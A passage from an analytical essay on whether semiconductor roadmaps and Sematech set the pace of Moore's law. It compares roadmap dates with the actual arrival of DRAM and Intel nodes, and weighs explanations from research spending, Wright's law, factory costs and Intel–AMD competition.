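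Universities mattered most for the distant targets. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan 2017) reports a talk in which Gargini said that a new technology needs about ten years of research, and that more money can't shorten this by much. Universities do the work cheaply, so an industry that knows its problems 15 years ahead can afford to begin early. "If you start early enough, time is free," he said. A red entry for 2013 in a table from 2001 gave researchers 12 years' notice.

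This argument explains how a roadmap might prevent a long delay better than it explains why a new node arrives every two or three years. If researchers begin work on a new transistor ten years before it is needed, the industry is less likely to stall when the old design fails. But a roadmap that called for a new node every four years would provide the same benefit.

The roadmap process cost about $1 million a year, roughly 0.5 percent of Sematech's annual budget at its peak. Garcia reported that chipmakers seemed to be saving 10 to 25 percent of their internal research costs by duplicating less work. If so, the savings far exceeded the cost, but the estimate came from what she called an informal look, and her interviewees all worked for the consortium that had helped organize the roadmap.

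Sematech also had an interest in the roadmap's contents. Its staff and advisers chaired many of the 1992 groups, so the consortium helped write the list of problems that it then received money to solve. *SEMATECH and the national technology roadmap* (1995) describes a neater division of labour, in which the roadmap dealt with the industry's needs and Sematech with solutions. The association also wrote one of the two 1992 reports for officials in Washington who decided on funding. The authors had some reason to make the needs look urgent.

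Nobody was obliged to meet the roadmaps' dates. Kyu points out that the roadmaps contained no plan for carrying out the research and made no person or organization responsible for a milestone. A notice on the international editions stated that they were for "technology assessment only" and took no account of commercial considerations for individual products or equipment. This wording suited competitors who could legally plan research together but not agree on products or prices. It also meant that a toolmaker who invested to meet a date had no promise that any chipmaker would buy the tool.

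### Wafers that arrived too soon

When the industry moved from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, nearly every machine in a factory had to change to handle the larger size, which holds more chips. The 1994 roadmap expected the industry to use 300-millimetre wafers for the nodes due in 2001 and 2004. Moore said that chipmakers had to make the move in "lock step" because equipment companies could not afford to develop separate new generations of machines for both sizes.

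The equipment companies invested before chipmakers were ready to buy, and some suppliers blamed Sematech for starting too early. At the 2001 symposium, the economist David Mowery said that toolmakers had mistakenly relied on the roadmap to time their spending and so had paid for a new generation of equipment too soon. They were in the position of the firm in the suppliers' game that goes fast while another goes slow.

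The episode is some of the best evidence that suppliers took the dates seriously, because they lost money by acting on them. It also shows that publishing a date was not enough to make the industry meet it. George Scalise of the trade association said that a roadmap was "not an architectural blueprint" and attributed the delay to several economic forces, including the industry's cycle of booms and slumps.

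Mowery did not blame the roadmap for the timing, but he worried more broadly that agreement on one path could discourage less orthodox alternatives. Garcia's interviewees openly described roadmapping as a way to pick winners and losers among technologies, though not among companies. Gargini went further in 2017, arguing that a new manufacturing technology can have only one winner because the whole industry has to agree on it. Spencer and Seidel reported an objection from universities, where most believed that individual researchers and their students should choose what to study. The two also conceded that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished.

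The roadmap's writers tried to keep some choices open. In 1994 the lithography group predicted an eventual move away from optical printing but did not name a preferred successor. From 2003 the roadmap had larger sections on wireless chips and on experimental devices that might replace the standard transistor. But all the early editions dealt only with CMOS, the type of silicon circuit that made up over 75 percent of the market. Kyu calls this a lucky choice, because CMOS went on shrinking for so long. It is hard to tell whether this choice kept a better technology from being funded, because unfunded projects leave few results to compare.

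The people who ran the roadmaps disagreed about how much they had achieved. Gargini's *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) credits the roadmaps with leading the industry through its crises, though he had chaired them for many years. He was less impressed by Sematech. In McLellan's account of the 2017 talk, the consortium's members worried about helping their competitors, and some saw it as a way to get public money for work they had planned anyway. Intel turned to imec, a Belgian research centre then much smaller than Sematech. By 2007, imec had a working version of a new transistor gate that the industry badly needed. If this account is right, the roadmap's list of needs was useful even where Sematech, which was set up to meet them, was not.

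Doering made a more modest claim. Asked why new nodes had begun to arrive about every two years when the roadmap had projected three, he said firms had adopted the shorter cycle for purely competitive reasons. He added that the roadmap might have encouraged them by putting "a stake in the ground" that they could try to pass.

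## Roadmap dates compared with the dates chips arrived

Each roadmap gave a year for every node, but it is hard to check whether the industry kept to this timetable because a node's arrival can be dated in several ways. A chipmaker may announce a node one year, ship a few chips the next and reach large volumes the year after.

*Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of the international roadmap (ITRS), says a node enters production when a factory using production equipment first ships more than 10,000 chips a month, provided a second company follows within three months. The 2003 edition added an explicit requirement that customers had tested and approved the chips.

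The stricter rule moved the DRAM dates a year later. The 2001 edition assumed that DRAM makers had reached 250 nanometres in 1997 and 180 in 1999. When the makers supplied data under the new rule, those years became 1998 and 2000, and the date for 130 nanometres moved from 2001 to 2002. The table uses the stricter dates for DRAM. The Intel dates are the ones Kyu lists for the company's processors, and they don't depend on a second maker.

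| Node (nanometres) | 1992 and 1994 editions | Later editions | DRAM production | Gap from the 1994 date | Intel processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1995 | | 1995 | None | March 1995 |
| 250 | 1998 | | 1998 | None | January 1998 |
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 (1997 and 1999 editions) | 2000 | 1 year early | October 1999 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2002 (1999 edition), 2001 (2001 edition) | 2002 | 2 years early | July 2001 |

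The 1992 edition listed 120 nanometres instead of 130. Sources disagree about whether the 1997 edition already called for 180 nanometres in 1999. Flamm reports that it did, while the 2000 update of *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* credits the 1999 edition with moving that node forward a year.

Chips arrived on time or early throughout the 1990s. However, the roadmap was a poor forecast because its error grew with each node.

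### Who set the two-year pace

Flamm's history uses the looser dates. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps kept the old three-year interval between generations, but 250-nanometre chips arrived a year early. The 1997 edition called for another two-year step. The 1999 edition called for a return to three years, but chipmakers ignored it and introduced 130-nanometre chips in 2001.

Judging by those dates, the roadmap mostly followed the industry. Firms had completed a two-year step before any edition scheduled one, and they kept up that pace when an edition scheduled a slower one. By July 2000 the roadmap committee was proposing to move 130 nanometres from 2002 to 2001. The committee considered three scenarios for the years after that, all of which returned to a three-year interval.

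The stricter dates contradict part of this account. DRAM makers reached 250 nanometres in 1998, the year given in the 1994 edition. Their first two-year interval ran from 1998 to 2000, after the 1997 edition had called for one. They reached 130 nanometres in 2002, the year given in the 1999 edition, which they had supposedly ignored. The interval from 2000 to 2002 was only two years because they had reached 180 nanometres a year later than the 1999 edition said.

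Intel's dates fall between the two versions. The company took 34 months to go from 350 to 250 nanometres, then 21 months for each of the next two steps. The first 21-month step also came after the 1997 edition, but Intel reached 130 nanometres well before the date in the 1999 edition.

Even with the stricter dates, the 1997 edition probably didn't cause the faster pace, because firms must have been well into developing their 180-nanometre processes by the time it came out. A plan from 1992 is a better candidate because it came early enough for toolmakers to respond. That year, Sematech adopted a strategy of cutting the interval between its members' nodes from three years to two, according to Flamm (2009) in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*.

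But the roadmaps that Sematech helped to organize in 1992 and 1994 still had three-year intervals. A toolmaker that worked to the published dates would have been late for a two-year schedule. If Sematech did speed up the industry, it must have done so through its own projects and what its members told their suppliers, rather than through the roadmaps.

Flamm became more confident that coordination had worked. In 2004 he thought it might be impossible to separate its effect from other influences. In 2009 he wrote that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded in altering the tempo of innovation". He cited a common belief in the industry that coordination had helped, but offered no new test that could rule out competition from South Korea and Taiwan as the cause. He also disclosed that, as a government official, he had played a significant role in devising the policy of opening Sematech to foreign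 firms.

The roadmap's authors described a different kind of influence in 2003, writing that companies often used its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule in order to lead the industry. This agrees with Doering's remark about a stake in the ground. A firm that read "2004" in the roadmap learned roughly when its competitors would be ready, and it could profit by being ready in 2003. If many firms reasoned this way, the published dates turned out to be wrong because they influenced the pace.

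This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared expectation sets the interval. The 1999, 2001 and 2003 editions accepted a fast pace for the recent past and forecast a slower one for the future. If firms had followed the published forecasts, they would have slowed down after 1999. Flamm reports repeated calls for a slower cycle to improve profits, but firms had not heeded them when he wrote in 2009. Like the two memory makers in the earlier example, no firm could safely slow down while there was a decent chance that its rivals would not.

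### What the faster schedule was worth

Flamm also worked out how much a shorter interval should lower the cost of a chip's components. He started from an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per area × area of chip) ÷ components per chip

The cost of processing a given area of good silicon had stayed roughly constant, because larger wafers and better yields offset dearer equipment. Each node halved the area that a component needed. With nothing else changing, each node therefore halved the cost of a component. If nodes arrive every T years, the yearly fall is

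1 − 0.5^(1/T)

which is 21 percent for three years and 29 percent for two.

Better layout, which Flamm calls ingenuity, also made each new DRAM chip about 30 percent smaller than finer printing alone would have. So the cost of a component fell to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of its previous value with each node.

| Interval between nodes | Finer printing only | With DRAM-style ingenuity |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 21% a year | 30% a year |
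| Two years | 29% a year | 41% a year |

The 30 percent figure agrees well with history. Quality-adjusted prices of both DRAM and microprocessors fell about 30 percent a year between 1974 and 1995. The agreement is less impressive for DRAM, because Flamm had used DRAM chip sizes to estimate the effect of ingenuity.

In the late 1990s, however, prices fell much faster than the two-year schedule could explain. Intel's microprocessors became about 62 percent cheaper each year between late 1995 and late 1999, after adjusting for quality. At the old rate of 30 percent a year, something that cost a dollar in late 1995 would have cost 24 cents by late 1999. At 41 percent, the rate the two-year schedule could explain, it would have cost 12 cents. At the actual rate of 62 percent, it cost 2 cents.

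Flamm attributed the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand, fiercer competition and shorter product lives. His 2009 price table supports this explanation. Prices of diodes and other single-component devices, which hardly depend on the latest lithography, rose about 4 percent a year from 1991 to 1995, then fell 9 percent a year over the next four years. Faster introduction of new nodes can't explain much of that change, so some wider influence was probably lowering prices across the industry.

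By 2009 Flamm had a more detailed estimate for microprocessors. He attributed about half of the fall in their quality-adjusted price to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to better design and other causes. Perhaps a sixth to a third of the manufacturing half was due to the shorter interval between nodes. The upper figure follows from shortening the interval from three years to two. The industry then completes half a node a year instead of a third of a node, so a third of its yearly progress comes from the change.

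Multiplying these shares together attributes between 8 and 17 percent of the total fall to the faster schedule. Flamm warned that this understates the benefit, because smaller transistors can also be faster. Still, even if coordination caused the entire change of pace, it would explain only a modest part of the cheap computing of the late 1990s.

### Nodes in name only

Dates become much harder to compare after 2003, because makers stopped naming nodes after anything the roadmap measured. Several logic makers announced 90-nanometre manufacturing that year, but the half-pitch of the lowest metal wiring on these chips was 110 to 120 nanometres, according to the roadmap. The makers explained that their "90" was an average of the half-pitch and the printed length of the transistor's gate, which was about 65 nanometres.

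Intel's later nodes look remarkably early beside the 2001 roadmap if one takes the names at face value.

| Name of node (nanometres) | Date in the 2001 edition | Intel processors | Months since Intel's previous node | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2004 | May 2004 | 34 | None |
| 65 | 2007 | January 2006 | 20 | 1 year early |
| 45 | 2010 | November 2007 | 22 | 3 years early |
| 32 | 2013 | March 2010 | 28 | 3 years early |
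| 22 | 2016 | April 2012 | 25 | 4 years early |
| 14 | | Second quarter of 2015 | about 37 | |

Kyu dates the 45-nanometre chips to November 2008, which appears to be a year too late. Intel introduced a new gate insulator with that node, and *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online discussion of the roadmap's forecasts, dates the first chips with that insulator to 2007.

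The apparent lead largely disappears when one measures the chips. The closest metal lines on the most advanced logic chips of 2020, which makers sold as "5 nm", repeated every 36 nanometres, so the half-pitch was 18. The international roadmap's successor, quoted in EDACafe (2020), says that by the original definition the industry was in its 18-nanometre generation. It criticises makers for using numbers that matched no measurable quantity related to transistor density, and some companies for already announcing nodes below one nanometre.

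The 2003 roadmap set a half-pitch of 21 nanometres for logic chips in 2018. Extended at the same rate, its schedule reaches 18 nanometres in the spring of 2019. Chips with that half-pitch shipped in 2020, so the schedule the industry wrote 17 years earlier was off by about a year, although it had seemed far too cautious each time Intel announced a new node.

Half-pitch shrank from 120 nanometres in 2003 to 18 in 2020, which is about 5.5 steps of 30 percent, or one every 3.1 years. Over the same period, node names went from "90" to "5", which is 8.3 steps, or one every two years. Makers kept to the two-year schedule in their product names, while half-pitch shrank, on average, on the three-year schedule. Two endpoints are not enough to tell when the pace slowed, and designers can also raise density without finer wiring, but the names alone are not evidence that the industry kept the faster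 pace.

If firms felt obliged to appear on schedule, belief in Moore's law influenced what they announced, and announcements are much easier to change than factories.

### Targets that the industry missed

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, and by this measure memory makers fell behind their roadmap, even though their printing advanced faster than planned. The 1994 edition called for a 64-gigabit DRAM chip by 2010. The 2003 edition called for only 4 gigabits in volume production in 2010, or four fewer doublings. Part of the difference is that the 1994 table gave dates for first shipments, and newly introduced chips usually hold more than those already selling in volume.

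In 2003 the authors deliberately lengthened the doubling time for bits per chip from between one and a half and two years to between two and a half and three, because they wanted to keep chips below 140 square millimetres and a tighter memory layout was running late. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) also gives a commercial reason. The old trend implied that makers would be mass-producing 4-gigabit DRAM in 2003, but they were not, because there was no mass market for it. Allan (2010) reports that the 2009 edition delayed DRAM capacity by another year and brought flash memory forward by a year.

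The roadmap's forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, went wrong more abruptly. Kahng (2002) reproduces the 2001 edition's table, in which the clock rises from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007. The 2007 edition lowered the 2007 figure to 4.7 gigahertz and cut forecast growth from 17 percent a year to 8 percent. Over fifteen years, growth at 17 percent multiplies speed almost elevenfold, and growth at 8 percent only about threefold. The roadmap seems to have cut the rate again, to about 4 percent, in 2011. Even the 2007 edition's lower forecast was too high. It implies about 10 gigahertz by 2017, while Kyu, writing at about that time, describes typical clocks as often somewhat above 3.

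The problem was heat. The power that a switching circuit uses is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Under Dennard's rule, shrinking every dimension by a factor k divides both capacitance and voltage by k and allows a clock k times as fast. Each transistor then uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many fit into the same area, the chip gets no hotter. But if engineers can't lower the voltage, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from a given area rises by a factor of k². For a full node, k is about 1.4, so the heat doubles.

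Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current when switched off. The roadmap's forecasts of supply voltage became much more pessimistic in the same 2007 edition. By then makers had settled on a limit of about 120 watts per processor because of the cost of packaging and cooling. They used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip instead of making one processor faster.

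Dennard and his colleagues had warned in 1974 that leakage would not shrink along with everything else, and the 2001 roadmap discussed it at length. Earlier editions had also given the limited heat that affordable packaging could handle as one reason clock speeds would grow more slowly. Yet the authors did not add a limit on a processor's total power until 2007. They may have known that their earlier figures were unlikely. The editions described them as targets that were not necessarily "on the road to sure implementation". When the writer of the online discussion asked whether the targets had been wishful thinking, Dennard declined to judge, but replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

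The clock-speed forecasts are a useful comparison because the same committees published them alongside the half-pitch targets, in the same documents and for the same firms. Customers also wanted faster processors at least as much as denser ones. Makers roughly met the half-pitch targets but missed the clock-speed targets badly, apparently because only clock speed ran into a physical limit that they could not afford to work around.

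Larger wafers missed their dates for other reasons. The first roadmap expected wafers of up to 400 millimetres by 2007. According to Allan, the 2009 edition expected production on 450-millimetre wafers between 2014 and 2016. *Looking to the Future* (2016) reports that chipmakers were still using 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. No physical limit on the transistor stood in the way, so a shared timetable should have made this joint investment easier. But toolmakers had lost money on the early move to 300 millimetres and had good reason to doubt the next date.

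### Whether late chips caught up

Kyu's table of DRAM cell sizes can be used to test whether makers recovered from delays. The roadmap's 2001 edition scheduled cell sizes up to 2016. Each later edition gave a size for the year it appeared, which is a reasonable guide to what makers were then producing. The table below shows how far each of these sizes was ahead of or behind the 2001 schedule, assuming that cells shrank by a constant percentage each year between the scheduled dates.

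| Year | Cell size in that year's edition (square micrometres) | Position against the 2001 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.082 | 7 months late |
| 2005 | 0.0514 | 15 months late |
| 2007 | 0.0277 | 8 months late |
| 2009 | 0.0150 | 2 months early |
| 2011 | 0.00778 | 3 months early |
| 2013 | 0.00470 | 5 months late |
| 2017 | 0.00265 | 28 months late |

DRAM makers were more than a year behind the roadmap in 2005 and slightly ahead of it by 2009. This is the best evidence in the roadmap records of recovery from a delay, and at first sight it suggests that firms sped up to get back on a fixed schedule.

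The whole delay came from a tighter cell layout, which the 2003 edition had postponed from 2003 to 2008. Printing was on schedule. The 2001 schedule for 2005 assumed lines with a half-pitch of 80 nanometres and a cell that took up six squares of that width. At the same half-pitch, the cell size in the 2005 edition works out at eight squares. Once the tighter layout was ready, cells shrank by a quarter in addition to the usual gain from finer lines. That extra reduction equalled about one year of normal progress, almost exactly the time makers had lost.

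Firms made up the lost time because one part of the work had continued while another was late. They might have done this because they were committed to the dates, or they might equally have been finishing a profitable layout as soon as they could. Spending records from 2003 to 2009 could help distinguish these explanations if they showed firms moving extra staff and money to the late layout.

Intel may also have made up part of an early delay. After reaching 130 nanometres in July 2001, it took 34 months to reach 90. On a two-year schedule starting in 2001, the 90-nanometre chips were ten months late, the 65-nanometre chips six months late and the 45-nanometre chips four months late. The delay then grew to eight or nine months for the next two nodes and almost two years for 14 nanometres. The early recovery depends on dating the 90-nanometre node to May 2004, although logic makers had begun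 announcing it in 2003.

Intel's nine intervals are too few for the statistical test described earlier. The correlation between neighbouring intervals is −0.26, with a margin of error of about ±0.65. Using Kyu's date of November 2008 for 45 nanometres, which is wrong by a year, changes the correlation to −0.45, close to the −0.5 expected if Intel always made up for its delays. A single wrong date can therefore make an ordinary record look like that of a firm working to a calendar.

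The article in Semiconductor Digest finds a recovery in the 1990s by another method. It plots the smallest feature size against the total area of silicon that the industry had ever produced, instead of against time. If size s depends on cumulative output Q as

s = A × Q^(−b)

for constants A and b, the result is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Plotted this way, progress slowed between 1990 and 1995 and returned to its earlier trend between 1996 and 1998. What the industry called an acceleration was, on this view, the end of a slow period.

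The finding depends on the choice of axis. Plotted against time, the same feature sizes show no slowdown in the early 1990s, only faster progress later. Makers must have been producing silicon faster than they were shrinking transistors, then sped up the shrinking to catch up. They are very unlikely to have been aiming for this trend line, since their roadmaps set targets by year, not by area of silicon. If the recovery was real, revenue and experience from the extra production are more likely causes than a shared schedule.

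### After the international roadmap

By 2015 Intel could no longer keep the two-year interval. It took about three years to go from 22 to 14 nanometres, by Kyu's dates. Its 10-nanometre process, planned for 2016, did not reach large volumes until 2019. Intel had championed Moore's law for longer than any other company and had money, experienced engineers and a published timetable, but it did not keep the 10-nanometre process on schedule or make up the lost years at the next node.

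Intel's managers adjusted Moore's law to account for the slowdown. According to Knowledge (XXG), a site that copies Wikipedia articles, former chief executive Brian Krzanich called the slowdown a natural part of the law's history and cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent.

The last edition of the ITRS, published in 2016, predicted that features would shrink to a few nanometres by 2020–2025, after which making them smaller would be practically impossible. It predicted that makers would then build upwards, and it mocked "casual" observers who mistook the end of one method for the end of Moore's law. By this reasoning, almost any improvement could count as keeping the law.

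Comparing the pace of progress before and after the ITRS ended is a poor test of whether coordination mattered, because progress had already slowed. According to the cell sizes in successive editions, DRAM cells shrank by about 24 percent a year from 2001 to 2013, but by only 13 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. Intel was also late with 14 nanometres before the last edition appeared. The closure therefore can't have caused the slowdown. More likely, slower progress made the old kind of roadmap less useful.

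Some coordination also continued. The engineers' institute IEEE took over with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which covers whole systems as well as chips. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) planned seven nodes from 2015 to 2030, spaced two and a half years apart. That was slower than the schedule of the late 1990s but faster than the old three-year one. A further edition, IRDS's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2022), followed.

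Suppliers may also need a public timetable less than they did in 1992. Kyu describes how the rising cost of factories concentrated advanced manufacturing in the largest companies. A toolmaker with only a few possible customers for its newest machine can ask each of them when they will need it.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the leading maker of advanced logic chips, began volume production of its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. The gaps between these dates are between two and a half and three years, close to the intervals in the early roadmaps.

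Each node now brings a smaller gain, though. SemiAnalysis reports TSMC's claim that its 2-nanometre process increases density by a factor of more than 1.15, with transistors that are either 15 percent faster or use 30 percent less power. Historically, a node doubled density. If every node instead increased it by a factor of 1.15 and took three years, density would double about every fifteen years. TSMC gave 1.15 as a minimum, and this is only one process. Still, a manufacturer can evidently launch nodes at nearly the traditional interval while components per chip fall far behind the traditional schedule.

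## Economic studies of other explanations for the steady pace

Several different causes would have produced similar arrival dates for new chips, so the dates alone can't show why chips improved so steadily. Economists have studied some of these causes separately, including research spending, production experience, competition and joint research. Few of them asked whether Moore's law was self-fulfilling, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

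### Eighteen times as much research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They had set out the calculation in a 2017 working paper with the same title. They added up the research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a degree to get the number of skilled people the industry could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

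"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumed that components per chip had doubled every two years throughout, rather than measuring the pace of progress separately. Under that assumption, research productivity fell as fast as research effort rose, by 6.8 percent a year. The study therefore shows how much more research effort it took to keep up the pace, but it does not establish that the pace was steady or explain why it would have been.

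The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted and how much of it was about chips. Semiconductors, for example, accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent in 2010.

| Research counted | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | Time for effort to double |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years |
| Each firm's research weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 14.5 years |
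| Broader count, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 9.1 years |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 5.1 years |

The figure for Intel mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating steady percentage growth as the normal result of steady research. Doubling the number of components on a chip today adds millions of times as many components as it did in 1970, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. If components doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, each researcher in 2014 was adding about 165,000 times as many components per chip as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the relevant question for Moore's law, which is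 about doublings.

The 18-fold rise in research effort exactly offsets the 18-fold fall in productivity only because the study assumes a constant pace, so the match is not evidence that people were aiming at a target. Even a match found without that assumption would not require a target, because steady growth in research tends to produce steady progress by itself.

Suppose each doubling makes the next one 14 percent harder, and research effort grows 7 percent a year. Over two years effort grows by about 14 percent, just enough to keep up a two-year doubling. If firms moved faster, the work would get harder more quickly than effort grew, and they would slow down. If they moved more slowly, effort would get ahead of the difficulty, and they would speed up. The pace settles at approximately

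doublings per year = yearly growth of effort ÷ extra difficulty per doubling

which here is 7 ÷ 14, or half a doubling a year. The pace also changes slowly. If the growth of effort fell to 3.5 percent a year, the doubling time would eventually reach four years, but after a decade it would still be only about 2.6.

Growing sales could have funded that steady increase in research. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon 2011) reports that from 1993 to 2004 Intel spent an average of 11 percent of its revenue on research, and AMD, its main competitor in processors, spent 20 percent. Both shares were fairly constant. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow 1996) reports that research in a sample of Sematech members averaged 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. These shares changed little while the industry's sales grew many times over, so most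 of the extra research money must have come from extra sales.

Sales probably grew fast enough to pay for the whole 18-fold increase in research effort over 43 years. If researchers' pay rose 5 percent a year, research budgets had to grow about 12 percent a year, a little less than the 13.6 percent annual revenue growth that Moore's figures imply.

The same numbers fit a target-driven trend, because a firm determined to double density every two years would not have had to sacrifice anything else while its sales were growing that fast. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling as a goal, but they also suggest that demand for such a widely useful technology drew in researchers so quickly that new ideas became harder to find. Yearly totals for the whole industry can't distinguish between the two explanations.

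### The rising cost of factories

Chipmakers have to pay for factories as well as research. According to an informal rule called Rock's law, after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. That is 19 percent a year, faster than the industry's revenue grew in Moore's figures. If both rates continued, the share of the industry's revenue needed to build one factory would double about every 15 years.

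But the factory cost per component would still fall. If a new factory cost twice as much as one built four years earlier and processed the same area of silicon, but put four times as many components in each square millimetre, its cost per component would be half as much. Transistors could therefore keep getting cheaper while fewer and fewer firms could afford a factory.

Factory costs may have risen more slowly than the rule implies. In the mid-1980s Intel declined to spend $400 million on factories for its one-megabit memory chip, and in 2015 Samsung was planning a plant that would cost about $14 billion. That is a 35-fold increase, or a doubling about every six years, though the projects may not have been of comparable size.

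Firms with expensive factories have a reason to introduce new nodes more slowly, because using the same equipment for longer spreads its cost over more chips. Yet new nodes kept arriving on a short cycle, which suggests a strong pressure in the other direction, possibly from competitors, customers or a shared timetable.

### How growing output can draw a straight line

Another explanation is that firms improved by making more chips. The engineer Theodore Wright described this effect in a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarizes his explanation: workers became more familiar with the manufacturing process, used materials better and got better tools. Wright's law is the generalization that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles:

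C = A × Q^(−b)

Here C is the cost of one unit, Q is total output so far, and A and b are constants. The formula doesn't include time, but if output grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially with time.

If an industry's total output doubles every year and its cost falls 30 percent with each doubling, its cost after two years is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was.

| Year | Total output so far | Cost per component |
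|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 49 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | 6 |

On a logarithmic scale these costs form a straight line, with a halving about every two years. Nobody in this industry has a target or knows what the others are planning. In general, if total output doubles every T years, then

log₂ C = log₂ C₀ − (b/T) × t

so the line is straight for as long as output keeps growing at the same rate. If output began to double only every two years, cost would take almost four years to halve.

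*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that Wright's law and Moore's law can be compatible. In this literature, "Moore's law" means that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared how well the two laws and several other formulas would have predicted the past costs of various technologies. They concluded that Wright's law "produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019).

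A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), reached a similar result. It reports forecasts by both methods, each based on a five-year window of past data. When one method predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law did only slightly better overall. One would expect this if output mostly grew at a steady rate, because the two formulas then give nearly the same forecast.

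The close match also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Suppose chipmakers follow a strict timetable that halves cost every two years, and learn nothing from experience. Customers respond to lower prices, so total output quadruples each time cost halves. The result is almost exactly the same table as before. An economist who plotted the industry's cost against its total output would find Wright's law, even though the timetable had caused both the lower cost and the higher output. A good fit to Wright's law therefore shows that an industry could have produced the same straight line without a self-fulfilling Moore's law, but it is not evidence against one.

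A long slump in output could help distinguish between the explanations. If the steady pace came from following a timetable, costs would keep falling on schedule, provided firms could still afford the work. If it came from Wright's law, costs would fall more slowly until output growth recovered, and the industry would not make up the lost time unless production later grew faster than before.

Wright's law also leaves out what most needs explaining in Moore's law, the new designs and manufacturing processes it depends on, because Wright studied better ways of making a fixed design. In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) report that they had found a steep learning curve in chip production. Most of the knowledge stayed inside the firm that gained it, but a significant fraction spread to others. The slides for *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* describe Irwin and Klenow's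 1994 study of memory chips as the last rigorous evidence on the subject.

Learning of this kind explains why a chip becomes cheaper after its launch. Goettler and Gordon describe the same process at Intel and AMD, where experience with a design raised the yield and allowed the firms to sell faster versions of it, with about eight speeds per design. Learning could explain why the next node arrived two or three years later only if experience with one generation also helped engineers develop the next. It probably did, since many manufacturing problems recur, but learning curves for individual products don't measure this effect.

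### Intel without AMD

If competition enforced the pace, chips should have improved more slowly when firms had fewer competitors. Goettler and Gordon tested this using quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on processors for personal computers. Intel and AMD together sold 95 percent of these processors.

Goettler and Gordon built a model in which Intel and AMD choose prices and research spending every quarter. Customers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have and wait for something better. Goettler and Gordon adjusted the model until its average prices, market shares and rates of improvement resembled the real ones. They then simulated the industry without AMD, and again with AMD replaced by a firm as strong as Intel.

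| Simulated industry | Improvements to the best processor per quarter | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $297 | $1,672 million |
| Two firms like Intel | 0.501 | $147 | $652 million |

Goettler and Gordon estimate that Intel would have improved its processors about 4 percent faster without AMD. Processors last for years, so Intel's new chips compete with the ones it has already sold. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements. A monopolist has to make its new chips enough better than its old ones that owners will replace them, and it can charge more when it succeeds. Two equally strong firms would cut prices so far that research would be less profitable.

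Removing AMD had little effect. Actual processor performance doubled about every 21 months, and a 4 percent faster pace would shorten that by less than a month. A competitor as strong as Intel would have made more difference, lengthening the doubling time to about 25 months.

Flamm argued that no firm could safely slow down while its competitors might keep going. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with his argument, because he was describing a firm with competitors, and Goettler and Gordon removed the competitor. Intel might have lost badly if it had slowed down while AMD kept going, but it might still have kept the same pace without AMD because it needed to sell upgrades. If so, competition was enough to keep Intel moving but wasn't necessary, and neither was a shared belief in Moore's law.

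The result depends heavily on how quickly first-time buyers arrive. If they had arrived fast enough, Intel would have relied less on selling replacements for its own chips, and as a monopoly it would have improved its products more slowly than the two firms did. The result also reverses if firms set prices without considering how current sales affect future sales.

Memory chips differ from processors in ways that make the result hard to transfer. Several firms sold nearly identical DRAM chips, and in the 64-kilobit race, one group of makers kept the generation on schedule when another fell behind. A monopolist with the same technical problems might have been late.

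The model also can't rule out a shared timetable as an explanation for the steady pace. Goettler and Gordon fitted it to the actual average pace, so the fact that it reproduces that pace isn't independent evidence of the cause. Their estimates of how much progress research spending could buy come from years when suppliers were already using the national and international roadmaps, so removing AMD from the model doesn't remove whatever help Intel got from those suppliers.

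Their data show that progress was irregular from one quarter to the next. In more than a fifth of the quarters, the performance of the best Intel and AMD processors did not improve, and in nearly another fifth it rose by over 20 percent. Performance is not the same as components per chip, but the average doubling time of seven quarters shows none of this unevenness.

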